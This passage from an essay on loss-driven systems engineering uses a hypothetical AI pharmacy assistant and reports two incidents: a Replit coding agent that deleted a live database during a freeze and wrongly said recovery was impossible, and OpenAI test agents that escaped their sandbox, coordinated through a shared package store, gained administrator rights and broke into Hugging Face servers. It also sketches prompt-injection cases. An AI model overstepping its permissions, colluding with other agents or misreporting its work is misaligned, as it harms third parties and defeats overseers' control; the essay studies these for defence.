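**System requirements** turn these needs into statements that engineers can test. Brtis and McEvilley want requirements for managing loss to be considered together with those for reliability, maintainability and similar qualities. For example, safety and security specialists could both use a requirement that the machine never dispense more than a patient's maximum dose, whatever caused the error in the order.

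**Architecture** is the arrangement of the system's main parts. Loss requirements must be complete and checked by this stage. The maximum-dose requirement, for example, rules out any arrangement in which the model enforces the limit itself, because a planted sentence that can change the proposed dose might also cause the model to ignore the limit. The people who propose architectures should therefore know the usual techniques for managing loss.

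**Designers** settle the details and need the same knowledge. In the pharmacy example, they would decide who may edit the table of maximum doses and what the machine does when the table is missing.

**Risk management** should cover the risks from all the disciplines in one plan. Otherwise the pharmacy may rate the same server failure low in its safety file and high in its continuity plan.

Brtis and McEvilley suggest that engineers who draw models of their systems add adversities to the diagram of everyone and everything that interacts with the system. In the pharmacy's diagram, a thief and a power cut would appear alongside the pharmacist and the prescribing doctor.

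### Winstead's eight principles

Mark Winstead, a systems security engineer at MITRE, looked for principles that the disciplines already share. He began with Michael Watson's published criteria for principles of systems engineering as a whole. A principle must hold at every stage of a system's life, for every type of system and in every context. It must also have support in the literature or the profession and not be a set of instructions.

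Winstead applied these criteria, somewhat loosely, to one published source for each of three disciplines. For safety he used a widely cited 2008 article by Möller and Hansson, and for security a list of 32 principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For resilience he used 14 principles by Jackson and Ferris. Many dropped out because they apply only to design. He restated the rest in more general terms and arrived at eight candidates:

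1. Minimise hazards.
2. Control the hazards that remain, including when the system moves from one acceptable state to another.
3. Use proven processes, methods and materials where they make the system as trustworthy as it needs to be.
4. Enable people to prevent, reduce and recover from loss.
5. Look for the simplest solution.
6. Build systems that can change without becoming worse at managing loss.
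7. Make every action traceable to whoever is responsible for it.
8. Provide more than one way to perform each critical task.

The first four come from safety, the next three from security and the last from resilience. Ten security principles passed the filter, and Winstead matched seven of them to candidates he had already taken from safety. For instance, security specialists want a failed component to leave the system's protections in place, which resembles the safety rule that a failed part should leave a machine in a safe state.

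This is some of the better evidence that the disciplines share a core. But Winstead judged the matches himself, and his general wording made them easier to find. He puts "least privilege", the rule that a component should have only the access its task requires, under minimising hazards. That is reasonable, but a pharmacy developer who had read only "minimise hazards" might never think to remove the assistant's permission to edit the dose table.

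The principles can also conflict. A second way of dispensing drugs satisfies the eighth principle but makes the pharmacy more complicated, which goes against the fifth. The third is hard to apply to language models, because a vendor may replace the model before the hospital has had time to learn how well it works.

Winstead then compared his eight candidates with Watson's general principles. Watson's needed only small additions, mainly about the system's environment and things engineers cannot know, but they did not make the candidates redundant. One suggested addition is that engineers should test systems under simulated adversity, not only in good conditions. For the assistant, that means testing with forged messages and broken connections as well as clean prescriptions.

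Winstead found that none of the specialists becomes unnecessary, even though the disciplines share so much. Everyone can work on minimising hazards, but it takes a security specialist to investigate malicious causes and a reliability specialist to investigate worn-out components. The specialists can share much of the analysis of stakeholders' needs and write some requirements jointly, but other requirements belong to one field. Winstead examined only three disciplines in detail, called his list a first draft and recommended workshops to settle it.

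### The rescue vehicle

Kenneth Cureton's article in the same issue gives an example of two disciplines with opposing requirements. Cureton drew on his experience as chief systems engineer for a proposed vehicle to return astronauts to Earth. In his thought experiment, a vehicle carries a crew to a space station and stays attached, typically for 90 days, until the crew needs it to go home.

Safety engineers would usually want the waiting vehicle partly active, with many sensors checking for dangers such as a leak and reporting often to the station. Reliability engineers would usually want it dormant, with few or no sensors powered and the station monitoring the connection from its own side. The sensors could reveal a leak in time to act on it, while a dormant vehicle may be more likely to start when the crew needs it. Cureton says loss-driven engineering would typically look for a balance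 with the best overall result for the station and the vehicle.

He then considers two emergencies. In one, the vehicle takes a badly ill astronaut to a hospital within 24 hours of leaving the station. Landing near the hospital is better for the patient, but it requires precise control, perhaps with wings or rockets, and endangers people on the ground if it goes wrong. Landing at a remote site is safer for people on the ground and allows a simpler design with parachutes, but it lengthens the patient's journey.

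In the other, a fire or a leak forces everyone to leave the station. The crew must board and detach within two minutes, and a fire could block the way to a single vehicle, so the station needs more than one. Nobody can predict who will use which vehicle. Any crew member must therefore be able to operate any vehicle alone, which requires full automation. But debris around the station may require someone to steer by hand, so each vehicle also needs manual controls.

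Cureton borrows the medical rule "first do no harm" to argue that a protective measure can be worse than the problem it solves. He shows convincingly that engineers need to consider several losses together, but not that they need a new approach to do so. He says loss-driven engineering differs from well-structured systems engineering because it harmonises the disciplines, but good systems engineers would claim to do that already. He also leaves detailed methods for finding the right balance out of his article, so a project team would still have to decide how many sensors to leave on.

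### The scheme applied to the pharmacy

The table applies the scheme to the pharmacy's four losses. The brackets show which discipline would normally deal with each adversity, although this varies between hospitals.

| Loss | Accidental adversity | Malicious adversity | Environmental adversity | Shared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: a patient comes to harm | A doctor types 50 mg instead of 5 mg (system safety) | A planted sentence makes the assistant propose ten times the right dose (security) | A flu outbreak leaves one pharmacist, who approves an excessive dose without reading it (resilience) | Software outside the model blocks any dose above the patient's limit |
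| L2: patient data reach the wrong people | The assistant copies another patient's record into a reply (security) | A planted sentence tells the assistant to send out a ward's drug lists (security) | After a flood, the pharmacy moves to a corridor where visitors can see the screens (resilience) | The assistant and its screens can open only one patient's record at a time |
| L3: the pharmacy cannot dispense | A faulty update stops the assistant (reliability) | Criminals lock the vendor's servers and demand a ransom (security) | A storm cuts off the power (resilience) | Staff print the current prescriptions every hour and practise dispensing by hand |
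| L4: someone steals drugs or money | A technician leaves the opioid cabinet open and a visitor takes a box (operational risk) | A thief forges an order for opioids (security) | A fire alarm empties the pharmacy and unlocks its doors (operational risk) | The cabinet relocks itself, opens only for two members of staff and counts its stock |

Separate departments might have found all twelve adversities, but each department would probably have proposed its own measure. Four measures in the table help with all twelve because they act on the loss, mostly regardless of its cause. The dose limit, for example, works the same way whether a tired doctor or a thief is responsible for the 50 mg dose.

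But the measures don't work equally well against every cause. Suppose the limit for one patient is 10 mg and the right dose is 2 mg. An attacker who knows the limit can ask for 9 mg, and the software will let it through. A typing error could produce 9 mg only by chance. The hospital still needs someone who studies how attackers behave, as Winstead's finding would suggest. The cabinet has a similar weakness, because two members of staff can both believe a forged order. Counting the stock detects a missing box but doesn't recover it.

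The measures also affect each other. The hourly printouts that keep the pharmacy working during a power cut contain patient data and anyone can pick them up, so the response to L3 makes L2 more likely. Hild and colleagues warn that a design can solve one problem of loss and create another. The hospital can easily notice this conflict because both losses are in the same table. It could keep the printouts in a locked drawer, as long as the night staff have the key.

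### Expected benefits and later work

Brtis and McEvilley expect that, with a unified approach, specialists would no longer repeat each other's analyses or collect the same data twice, and would overlook fewer losses. Specialists would also catch conflicts between their solutions, find measures that serve several disciplines at once and learn from one another.

The 2020 articles contain no measurements to support these expectations, such as hours saved, losses avoided or a comparison with a project that kept its disciplines separate. Endler draws on real projects to describe the difficulty of involving loss specialists and a way of getting them to agree on a process, but gives no figures for the results. Brtis and Cureton still called the benefits "potential" when they presented the idea at INCOSE's 2022 symposium. After five years, their next steps still included developing a definition,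 a taxonomy and a structure for requirements. They also planned to expand Winstead's principles and put Endler's recommendations into practice.

INCOSE has since included a section on the idea in the fifth edition of its *Systems Engineering Handbook* (2023), directly after separate sections on safety and security. The handbook still separates the loss disciplines from the main technical processes, which Endler complained about in the previous edition, but the two are now in neighbouring chapters.

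*A Framework for Viewing Quality Attributes from the Lens of Loss*, Brtis's article in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, gives a fuller account. It repeats the expected benefits and adds 18 design principles for controlling loss from the report by Hild and colleagues. These are more specific than Winstead's eight. One requires several authorised people or components to act together before an operation can proceed, as when the pharmacy's cabinet opens only for two members of staff. Another keeps a system well below the point at which loss begins. Hild and colleagues warn against treating such principles as rules to comply with, because the principles can conflict and some will not suit a given system.

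Outside INCOSE, the IET also describes a "growing chorus" of systems engineers who question the separate treatment of safety and security. It adds that people in transport often consider security mainly for its effect on safety, and should also think about financial, operational and privacy losses. INCOSE's magazine returned to the subject in February 2026 with an article that has the same title as Endler's from 2020. This interest is a reason to test the proposal. In a simple test, two similar projects could analyse the same system, one with separate teams and one with a pooled list, and an independent reviewer could count the scenarios each missed and the hours each spent.

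Work on machine learning has started to use loss-driven analysis too. In *On the role of loss-driven systems analysis in assessing AI ethics*, Cody, Freeman and Beling (2024) argue that an ethical assessment must also cover the systems, technologies and processes around the model. They propose identifying which of these a model needs through a loss-driven approach that borrows from systems-theoretic process analysis, a hazard analysis method that looks for inadequate control. The analysis yields ideas for safeguards and supporting systems, which principles from resilience engineering help turn into testable requirements.

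In the pharmacy, an assessment limited to the model might measure how often it proposes a wrong dose for old and young patients, or for men and women. Cody and colleagues would also ask what happens to a patient after a wrong proposal. A model with equal error rates for everyone could still do most of its harm at night, when one pharmacist is on duty and has little time to check. A testable requirement might be that the night pharmacist catches at least 95 of 100 planted errors. The hospital could meet it by adding staff, without changing the model.

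## The argument for integration and the objections to it

The case for combining the disciplines rests on four premises:

1. The same loss can come from an accident, a fault or an attack.
2. In AI systems, one weakness often leaves room for all three.
3. Specialists who work separately miss interactions between causes, and between the measures against them.
4. Joint work gains more than it costs.

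One can accept some of these premises and reject others. The hospital's security officer might agree that a typing error and a thief can produce the same overdose, and still see no reason to attend the safety pharmacist's hazard analysis. Two incidents with AI agents, one on the coding platform Replit and one at OpenAI, test the premises in practice.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the program and changed the database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that should have stopped all changes.

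According to SaaStr's later account, tests and live data shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The platform had no means of enforcing the freeze, so it existed only as an instruction, which he gave eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then wrote that recovery was impossible, but it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a description of the rollback function as covering database changes as well as code.

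Both main accounts depend on Lemkin and on statements by Replit's chief executive. Fortune also repeats the agent's explanation that it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its restore function. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

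### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger incident followed a year later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents that broke in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

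In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the events back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and attempted unsuccessfully to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board. They did not have to exploit a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May some agents had also found a way through the store to the internet.

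OpenAI staff noticed parts of this on three occasions:

- Around 26 May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the store down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator's rights, so they rebuilt the store and closed the routes they knew about.

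The leaders responsible for the July response still did not know about the message board or what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another route to the internet and started a new board.

Agents then found Hugging Face logins that were already exposed online. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was probably its own agents.

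OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, including METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the July message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for ready-made solutions. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

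For METR's study, three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much data that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or verify OpenAI's report, so the account of who noticed what in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

### Who would have owned each step

The table assigns each step to the discipline that would usually deal with it, and adds who else had a stake in it.

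| Step | Usual owner | Who else needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: tests and live data share a database | Security, as a matter of access rights | Resilience, because a failed test can take down the live service |
| Replit: the freeze is only an instruction | System safety, as a control that does not hold | Security, because a hijacked agent could ignore it too |
| Replit: the agent deletes live data | Unclear, since nothing had worn out and nobody had broken in | Operational risk, because customers may leave |
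| Replit: the agent wrongly rules out recovery | AI safety, as a false output | Resilience, because the user may give up on recovery |
| OpenAI: agents receive impossible tasks | Alignment | Security, because stuck agents probe their surroundings |
| OpenAI: agents exchange notes using a permitted login | Alignment | Security, because agents that pool discoveries can do more |
| OpenAI: agents gain administrator's rights | Security | Alignment, because the agents went far beyond their task |
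| OpenAI: the software store stops working | Reliability | Security, because intruding agents caused the outage |
| OpenAI: testing resumes | Unclear | Security and alignment, because the repair closed routes but did not change the agents' behaviour |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Security at Hugging Face, system safety at OpenAI | Operational risk at both, because of possible liability |

The boundaries between fields were not absolute, since responders who came to deal with an outage discovered an intrusion. The two steps with no clear owner are more worrying. Resuming the tests was a routine decision after a repair, and a specialist from one field could easily have approved it.

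### One loss, several causes

The same loss can come from an accident, a fault or an attack. This is almost true by definition, because a loss is defined without reference to its cause. Lemkin could have lost the same records to his own mistake, a failed disk or an intruder.

Hugging Face first treated the intrusion into its systems as a possible crime and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". A test based on intent would then reclassify the attack as an accident, although the agents had copied the same private code either way. If incidents are instead classified by the direction of harm, the break-in was a safety incident for OpenAI, whose system did the damage, and a security incident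 for Hugging Face, which suffered it.

This is a good reason to keep one list of losses, but it doesn't follow that all causes behave alike. Attackers adapt, so statistics about accidents do not carry over to them. Suppose the pharmacy assistant ignores 95 of every 100 stray instructions in ordinary messages (an invented figure). A thief can reword his message until one version works. Even if he learns nothing from his failures and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance, twenty attempts give him

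1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or a 64 percent chance of at least one success. In practice he does learn, so his chances are better still.

The objection is correct about how to estimate the causes of a loss, but it does not count against the common list. The break-in also makes the contrast between attackers and accidents less clear. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack anyone, yet when staff closed the known routes to the internet, the agents adapted as a human attacker would and found a new one within about two days. Safety engineers who analyse a capable agent therefore have to ask what a persistent searcher could find, as security specialists do. Many other accidents, such as power cuts, involve no search for weaknesses and remain as simple to analyse as before.

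### One weakness, several causes

Suppose a nurse forwards an old email to the pharmacy to explain a patient's history. The email contains a doctor's instruction from months ago to "double the evening dose until Friday". The assistant treats the instruction as current and proposes a double dose. It has misread the email, though the doctor and the nurse both acted in good faith.

A thief could send the same sentence as a prompt injection, to make the pharmacy release extra tablets that he plans to intercept. A software fault could also produce the double dose by copying a message from one patient's file into another's. In all three cases, the assistant follows text as an instruction when it should treat it only as information.

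Keeping outside text away from the ordering function would protect against all three, but other measures would not. A filter for suspicious wording will miss the nurse's email, which contains none, and the thief can learn to avoid the phrases it looks for. The hospital can estimate how often the assistant misreads documents by testing it on a sample of real messages, but testing for prompt injection requires people who try to defeat the assistant. The follow-up also differs, since the nurse may need a better form for patient histories, while the thief should be reported to the police.

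OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case between a misread document and prompt injection. Agents on the message board did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One agent reasoned that its task did not cover harm to Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Such a message can steer an agent much as prompt injection does, but no outsider had planted it.

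The Replit agent's weakness was that it could change live data. A mistaken, faulty or hijacked agent could have destroyed the records this way, and giving the agent a read-only copy instead prevents this in all three cases. A read-only copy does much less against theft, because a hijacked agent can still read the records and might send them elsewhere. Several causes of one loss may therefore depend on the same weakness, while a different loss needs its own protection.

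Two incidents cannot show that this happens "often", especially two that became news because they were unusual. Some weaknesses also belong mainly to one discipline. An ordinary program would almost never stumble on the obscure software flaws that let the agents into Hugging Face's servers, and those flaws mattered in an event without malicious intent only because the agents were searching for them. The premise is most convincing for what an AI agent has permission to do and whose text it follows, and less convincing for flaws in the ordinary software around it.

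### What separate work missed at OpenAI

OpenAI's three sightings in May, June and July look like strong evidence that separate analyses miss interactions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

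The incident does contain a real interaction between safety and security. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards its models need, which is a safety purpose. To get a realistic result, it switched safeguards off, so the isolation of the test computers had to provide much more of the protection. Flaws in the test then put that isolation under pressure. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. This 22 percent of the tasks accounted for 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the rest:

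(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents may also have worked longer on hard tasks, which would have given them more time to find the board, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of impossibility. But someone would have had little reason to think about network security if they checked only the quality of the test questions, or to count the unsolved questions if they checked only the network.

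The failure to stop the agents has two simpler explanations. One is that somebody had adequate information and made a poor decision. The people who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the store as a message board, and ending the test then might have prevented the break-in. They may have expected a hacking test to set off hacking alarms. An alignment specialist might have recognised unauthorised cooperation between agents as a serious finding in itself, but this is not certain.

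The other explanation is poor communication. In July, the leaders of the response lacked facts that colleagues had known for a week or more. A proper handover could have solved this without any joint analysis.

OpenAI's remedies suggest that it accepts part of each explanation. Its report still presents the lessons for security and alignment in separate chapters, but OpenAI also finds that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI plans shared rules on when to raise an alarm, which teams must respond and who may stop a test. If the safety, security and research teams receive a severe alarm and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

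OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, a method from alignment research, and connected it to the security team's alarms. The company says the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI revised the system after the incident, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a different incident.

The Replit case is weaker evidence for the premise. Keeping tests away from live data is basic good practice, and almost any experienced software engineer would have insisted on it. SaaStr was working without a developer, so its problem was a lack of specialists rather than a lack of contact between them.

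### Secrecy, patches and stable versions

Closer cooperation may expose conflicts between the disciplines' needs without resolving them. Security specialists keep details of unrepaired weaknesses secret, while safety specialists want people to discuss hazards openly. Security specialists also install patches quickly, but safety specialists need the system to stay unchanged long enough to test it.

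The conflict over secrecy is often manageable, because the two groups need not be talking about the same information. OpenAI told the maker of its package store about one of the flaws on 6 July, and published a detailed account of the whole incident in August. The pharmacy could likewise warn all its staff that a planted message can change a dose, without circulating the wording that works. Organisations also keep some information secret for other reasons. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty for intellectual property reasons. METR says the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

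Patching quickly is harder to reconcile with testing. Suppose the model vendor discovers a new way to plant instructions and offers a patched model the next day. The hospital needs two weeks to repeat its tests on 2,000 old prescriptions (again, the figures are invented). It can either keep running a model with a known weakness for those two weeks or install one whose doses nobody has checked.

Good design can make this choice easier. If separate software enforces the maximum dose and rarely changes, the hospital can patch the model quickly and still trust the limit. The company in the Austrian survey that certifies only its core safety functions takes a similar approach. But the limit won't stop errors below the maximum dose, so some of the conflict remains.

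Keeping the safety and security teams apart would not remove the conflict between them. The security officer would install the patch under his rules, the safety pharmacist would forbid it under hers, and whoever controlled the server would determine the outcome. The conflict is a reason to decide jointly whether to install the patch, even if each team continues to do its own analysis.

### Whether safety methods can take in threats

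Another worry is that merging the disciplines will dilute their expertise. People may learn one another's vocabulary and forms without learning the methods behind them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, finds that this had already happened in AI.

AI researchers had proposed ranking the harms of AI systems with threat scores such as DREAD, which security specialists use to rate vulnerabilities. Khlaaf objects that the scores are subjective, and that they rate individual vulnerabilities and do not model threats to the design as a whole. Khlaaf's main objection is that threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas the harm in question is often something the system does to its surroundings.

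Suppose the pharmacy assistant tends to propose adult doses for small teenagers. There is no attacker and nothing to exploit, so asking how easily someone could exploit the problem is not useful. A low exploitability score would hide a danger to many patients.

Khlaaf sees the same problem with the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which she thinks is closer to stress testing. If a vendor says it has red-teamed its model, a hospital could wrongly conclude that someone has tested the vendor's defences. Methods from hardware reliability are also poorly suited to software. They assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but software usually fails because of its design, as when the assistant doubled every order for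 the new syrup.

Khlaaf argues that a threat can count as a type of hazard, so a safety framework can often include threat models where harm is the main concern. Security specialists would study possible attacks, and their findings would feed into a wider assessment of harm.

Her own framework starts from an *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work properly. The description covers the application, the people involved, the ways something could reach the system, the assets at stake and characteristics such as age or disability. Analysts look for hazards within those conditions and rate each by probability and severity. The pharmacy's description might cover adult inpatients and messages from hospital accounts. A child's prescription or a message from an unknown address would fall outside it, and the hospital would have to decide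 how to handle each.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates why the wider assessment helps. In early July OpenAI closed specific vulnerabilities, as a team working from a list of vulnerabilities would. A list of hazards might also have included "agents act on systems outside their task", which was still a hazard when the tests resumed.

Khlaaf's argument has a gap in how it handles attacks, because her ratings need probabilities and the paper leaves open how to determine them. The paper also gives priority to a safety framework only where harm is the main concern, so a company worried mainly about the theft of trade secrets may prefer to start from security. The framework still needs security specialists, since someone has to know enough about attacks to write a useful threat model for it.

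Zhao draws on work by Johnson and Kelly, whose Safety-Security Assurance Framework keeps safety and security specialists largely independent and has them exchange information at set points. He reports their view that joint work is difficult partly because the two professions differ in their processes, information, language and philosophy. He defends separating such entangled subjects by pointing out that doctors distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments, which are also entangled. He takes the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument, not that the two problems are identical.

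A complete merger would also make it harder for teams to catch each other's mistakes. OpenAI concludes from the break-in that protective measures should overlap and be independent, so that the failure of one does not disable the others. If one team designs every measure, it may build the same wrong assumption into all of them. For example, a pharmacy team that assumes hospital email accounts are always genuine might design the message filter, the order check and the alarm on that basis. Separate teams can also share a wrong assumption, but they have more chances to notice it.

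### Gains and costs

The claim that the benefits of joint work outweigh its drawbacks has the least evidence. The engineers who proposed loss-driven systems engineering listed expected benefits without measuring them, and neither incident provides a comparison with a project done jointly.

A simple calculation shows what the hospital would need to know. Suppose joint work on the assistant costs €15,000 a year in staff time, and a serious incident that crosses the disciplines would cost €600,000 (both figures are invented). The work pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of such an incident by at least

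15,000 / 600,000 = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. If the probability is only 2 percent to begin with, joint work cannot break even on these terms. If it is 10 percent, preventing a quarter of the incidents would be enough. The hospital has no records that would distinguish the two cases, because the assistant is new. The calculation also counts only money. An injured patient matters beyond the compensation, which favours joint work, and time spent in meetings is time that specialists do not spend checking the assistant, which counts against it.

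The Hugging Face break-in shows how disruptive an incident can be. OpenAI mobilised staff across the company, hired outside experts, shut down the research models involved and delayed some training runs. But this disruption supports the case for joint work only to the extent that joint work would have prevented it. If a better handover on 5 July would have been enough to do so, cooperation that took little effort could have achieved most of the gain.

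Joint procedures can also cause losses. A rule that pauses activity after 30 minutes of doubt is reasonable for an experiment, which can usually wait. In a pharmacy, the same rule could delay antibiotics every time the specialists disagreed about an alarm.

### Degrees of integration

Integration can mean anything from agreeing on vocabulary to abolishing the separate disciplines. Supporters and critics disagree partly because they have different degrees of integration in mind.

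Two papers address safety and security in AI specifically. Qi and colleagues (2024) state their position in their title, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. A manager could follow that advice by exchanging information or even by making decisions jointly. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, focus on the distinction between the two fields, which specialists need to agree on whether or not they work together.

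| Degree | In the pharmacy | Positions that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Both specialists mean the same thing by "hazard" and "threat" | Zhao; Lin and colleagues |
| Shared information | The security officer sends the safety pharmacist examples of forged messages | Johnson and Kelly |
| Joint analysis | They examine one list of losses and causes | Khlaaf, within a safety framework; Brtis and McEvilley, through pooled lists |
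| Joint decisions | One group decides whether to install a patch or halt the assistant | OpenAI's plan for incidents |
| One discipline | A single team of loss specialists replaces the existing ones | None of these |

Leveson's broad definition of safety comes closest to a single discipline, but a broad definition does not require everyone to have the same training.

The premises support some degrees of integration much better than others. If one loss can have several causes, specialists need compatible terms and a common list of losses. If several causes can act through the same weakness, specialists also need to tell each other about the weaknesses they find. Neither premise requires them to do all their analysis together.

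The evidence for joint analysis is strongest where an AI agent's permissions, inputs and behaviour interact, because each of them concerns several disciplines. It is much weaker for problems such as wear on the dispensing machine's motor, which a reliability engineer can study alone and report on.

The case for joint decisions is separate from the case for a single discipline. When a patch would invalidate a safety test, or an alarm might justify a shutdown, somebody will make a decision, even if only by doing nothing. The hospital can give that decision to a group that hears both specialists without first proving that joint work is worthwhile in general. Creating a single discipline would require that proof, along with some assurance that the merged team would keep its specialist knowledge and its ability to catch its own mistakes.

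## How protective measures help and hinder one another

Whoever decides whether to install a patch or halt the assistant needs to know how the pharmacy's protective measures affect one another. Some support each other and some get in each other's way. Engineers have names for these relations and diagrams for analysing them, and researchers have recently measured how defences inside language models interact. (All the pharmacy figures in this section are invented.)

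### Four relations

The usual classification comes from research on industrial plants. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou, 2010) modelled how safety and security depend on each other. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) compared the methods then available, and later writers take four relations from it.

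*Conditional dependence* means that one property holds only if the other does. A front door keeps burglars out only while its lock works. In the pharmacy, the dose limit protects patients only if no outsider can edit the table of limits. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues argue in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* that this relation is always present, because every security measure has to work and every safety measure has to withstand tampering.

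With *mutual reinforcement*, a measure that serves one purpose also helps with the other. A fire door slows a fire and is harder to break down than an ordinary door. Similarly, the pharmacy's machine could dispense only orders that match a prescription in the patient's record. This check would catch both orders in which the assistant confused two patients and orders forged by a thief.

*Antagonism* is a conflict between protective requirements. The standard example is a front door that should be locked against burglars but unlocked in a fire. Similarly, if the pharmacy's computers lock an account after five wrong passwords, a stranger can't keep guessing, but a pharmacist who mistypes her password five times is also locked out while a patient waits for an antibiotic.

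*Independence* means the measures have no effect on each other. A handrail on the stairs does not affect the lock on the front door, and the guard that keeps technicians' fingers out of the dispensing machine does not affect who can read patient data.

Stoelinga and colleagues object that the classification leaves unclear whether the relations hold between requirements, between measures or between something else. The distinction matters because a different design may remove a conflict between two measures, but not one between two requirements. In the door example, "keep burglars out" and "let people out in a fire" are compatible requirements, because a door with a push bar opens from the inside and stays locked from the outside. The conflict arises only with an ordinary lock.

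The relation can also change with the situation. In the case study in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022), the same events affect each other differently in different scenarios.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack, crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike regularly sends its customers small files that describe new attack techniques, so that they don't have to wait for a new version of the program. One of these files caused the crashes, and CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes.

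CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February, when the company added a new type of detection rule. The rule's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test and every early file had a wildcard in the last field, which meant that any value was accepted and the program never read the missing input. The file of 19 July required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The software that checked each file before release was also written on the assumption that there were 21 inputs.

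Hospitals were among the customers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from internet scans of American hospital networks that were already under way to detect ransomware attacks. Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 had disruptions just after the update. The researchers identified 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including access to medical scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days. The internet scans cannot show whether staff found a way round the problem or whether any patient came to harm.

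In *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe the day at their employer, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina that recorded 8,647 crashes on about 14,500 devices. A restart fixed most of them, but technicians had to repair 729 by hand. Some of these had encrypted disks and needed a recovery key first, so the encryption that keeps a thief from reading a stolen computer also added a step to the repair.

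The hospitals had recently given clinical staff mobile phones, many of which kept working, so nurses could still give medication when nearby computers were down. By lunchtime the hospitals were also warning staff about swindlers posing as IT technicians, because a fault in a security product had given attackers a new pretext.

Fixing the programming error behind the outage required no trade-off between security and availability. Checking the length of a list does not weaken security, and CrowdStrike added such a check within a week. The way the company distributed the file, however, does involve a conflict between quick patching and thorough testing. The company now sends each file to small groups first and lets customers choose when to receive it. This limits the damage from a bad file, but some customers get a good file later.

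A second conflict arises because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. This lets it start early enough to catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike moves functions out of the kernel as new versions of Windows allow it, but says that Windows cannot yet support a strong security product that runs entirely outside the kernel. The severity of the conflict therefore depends partly on how Microsoft designs Windows.

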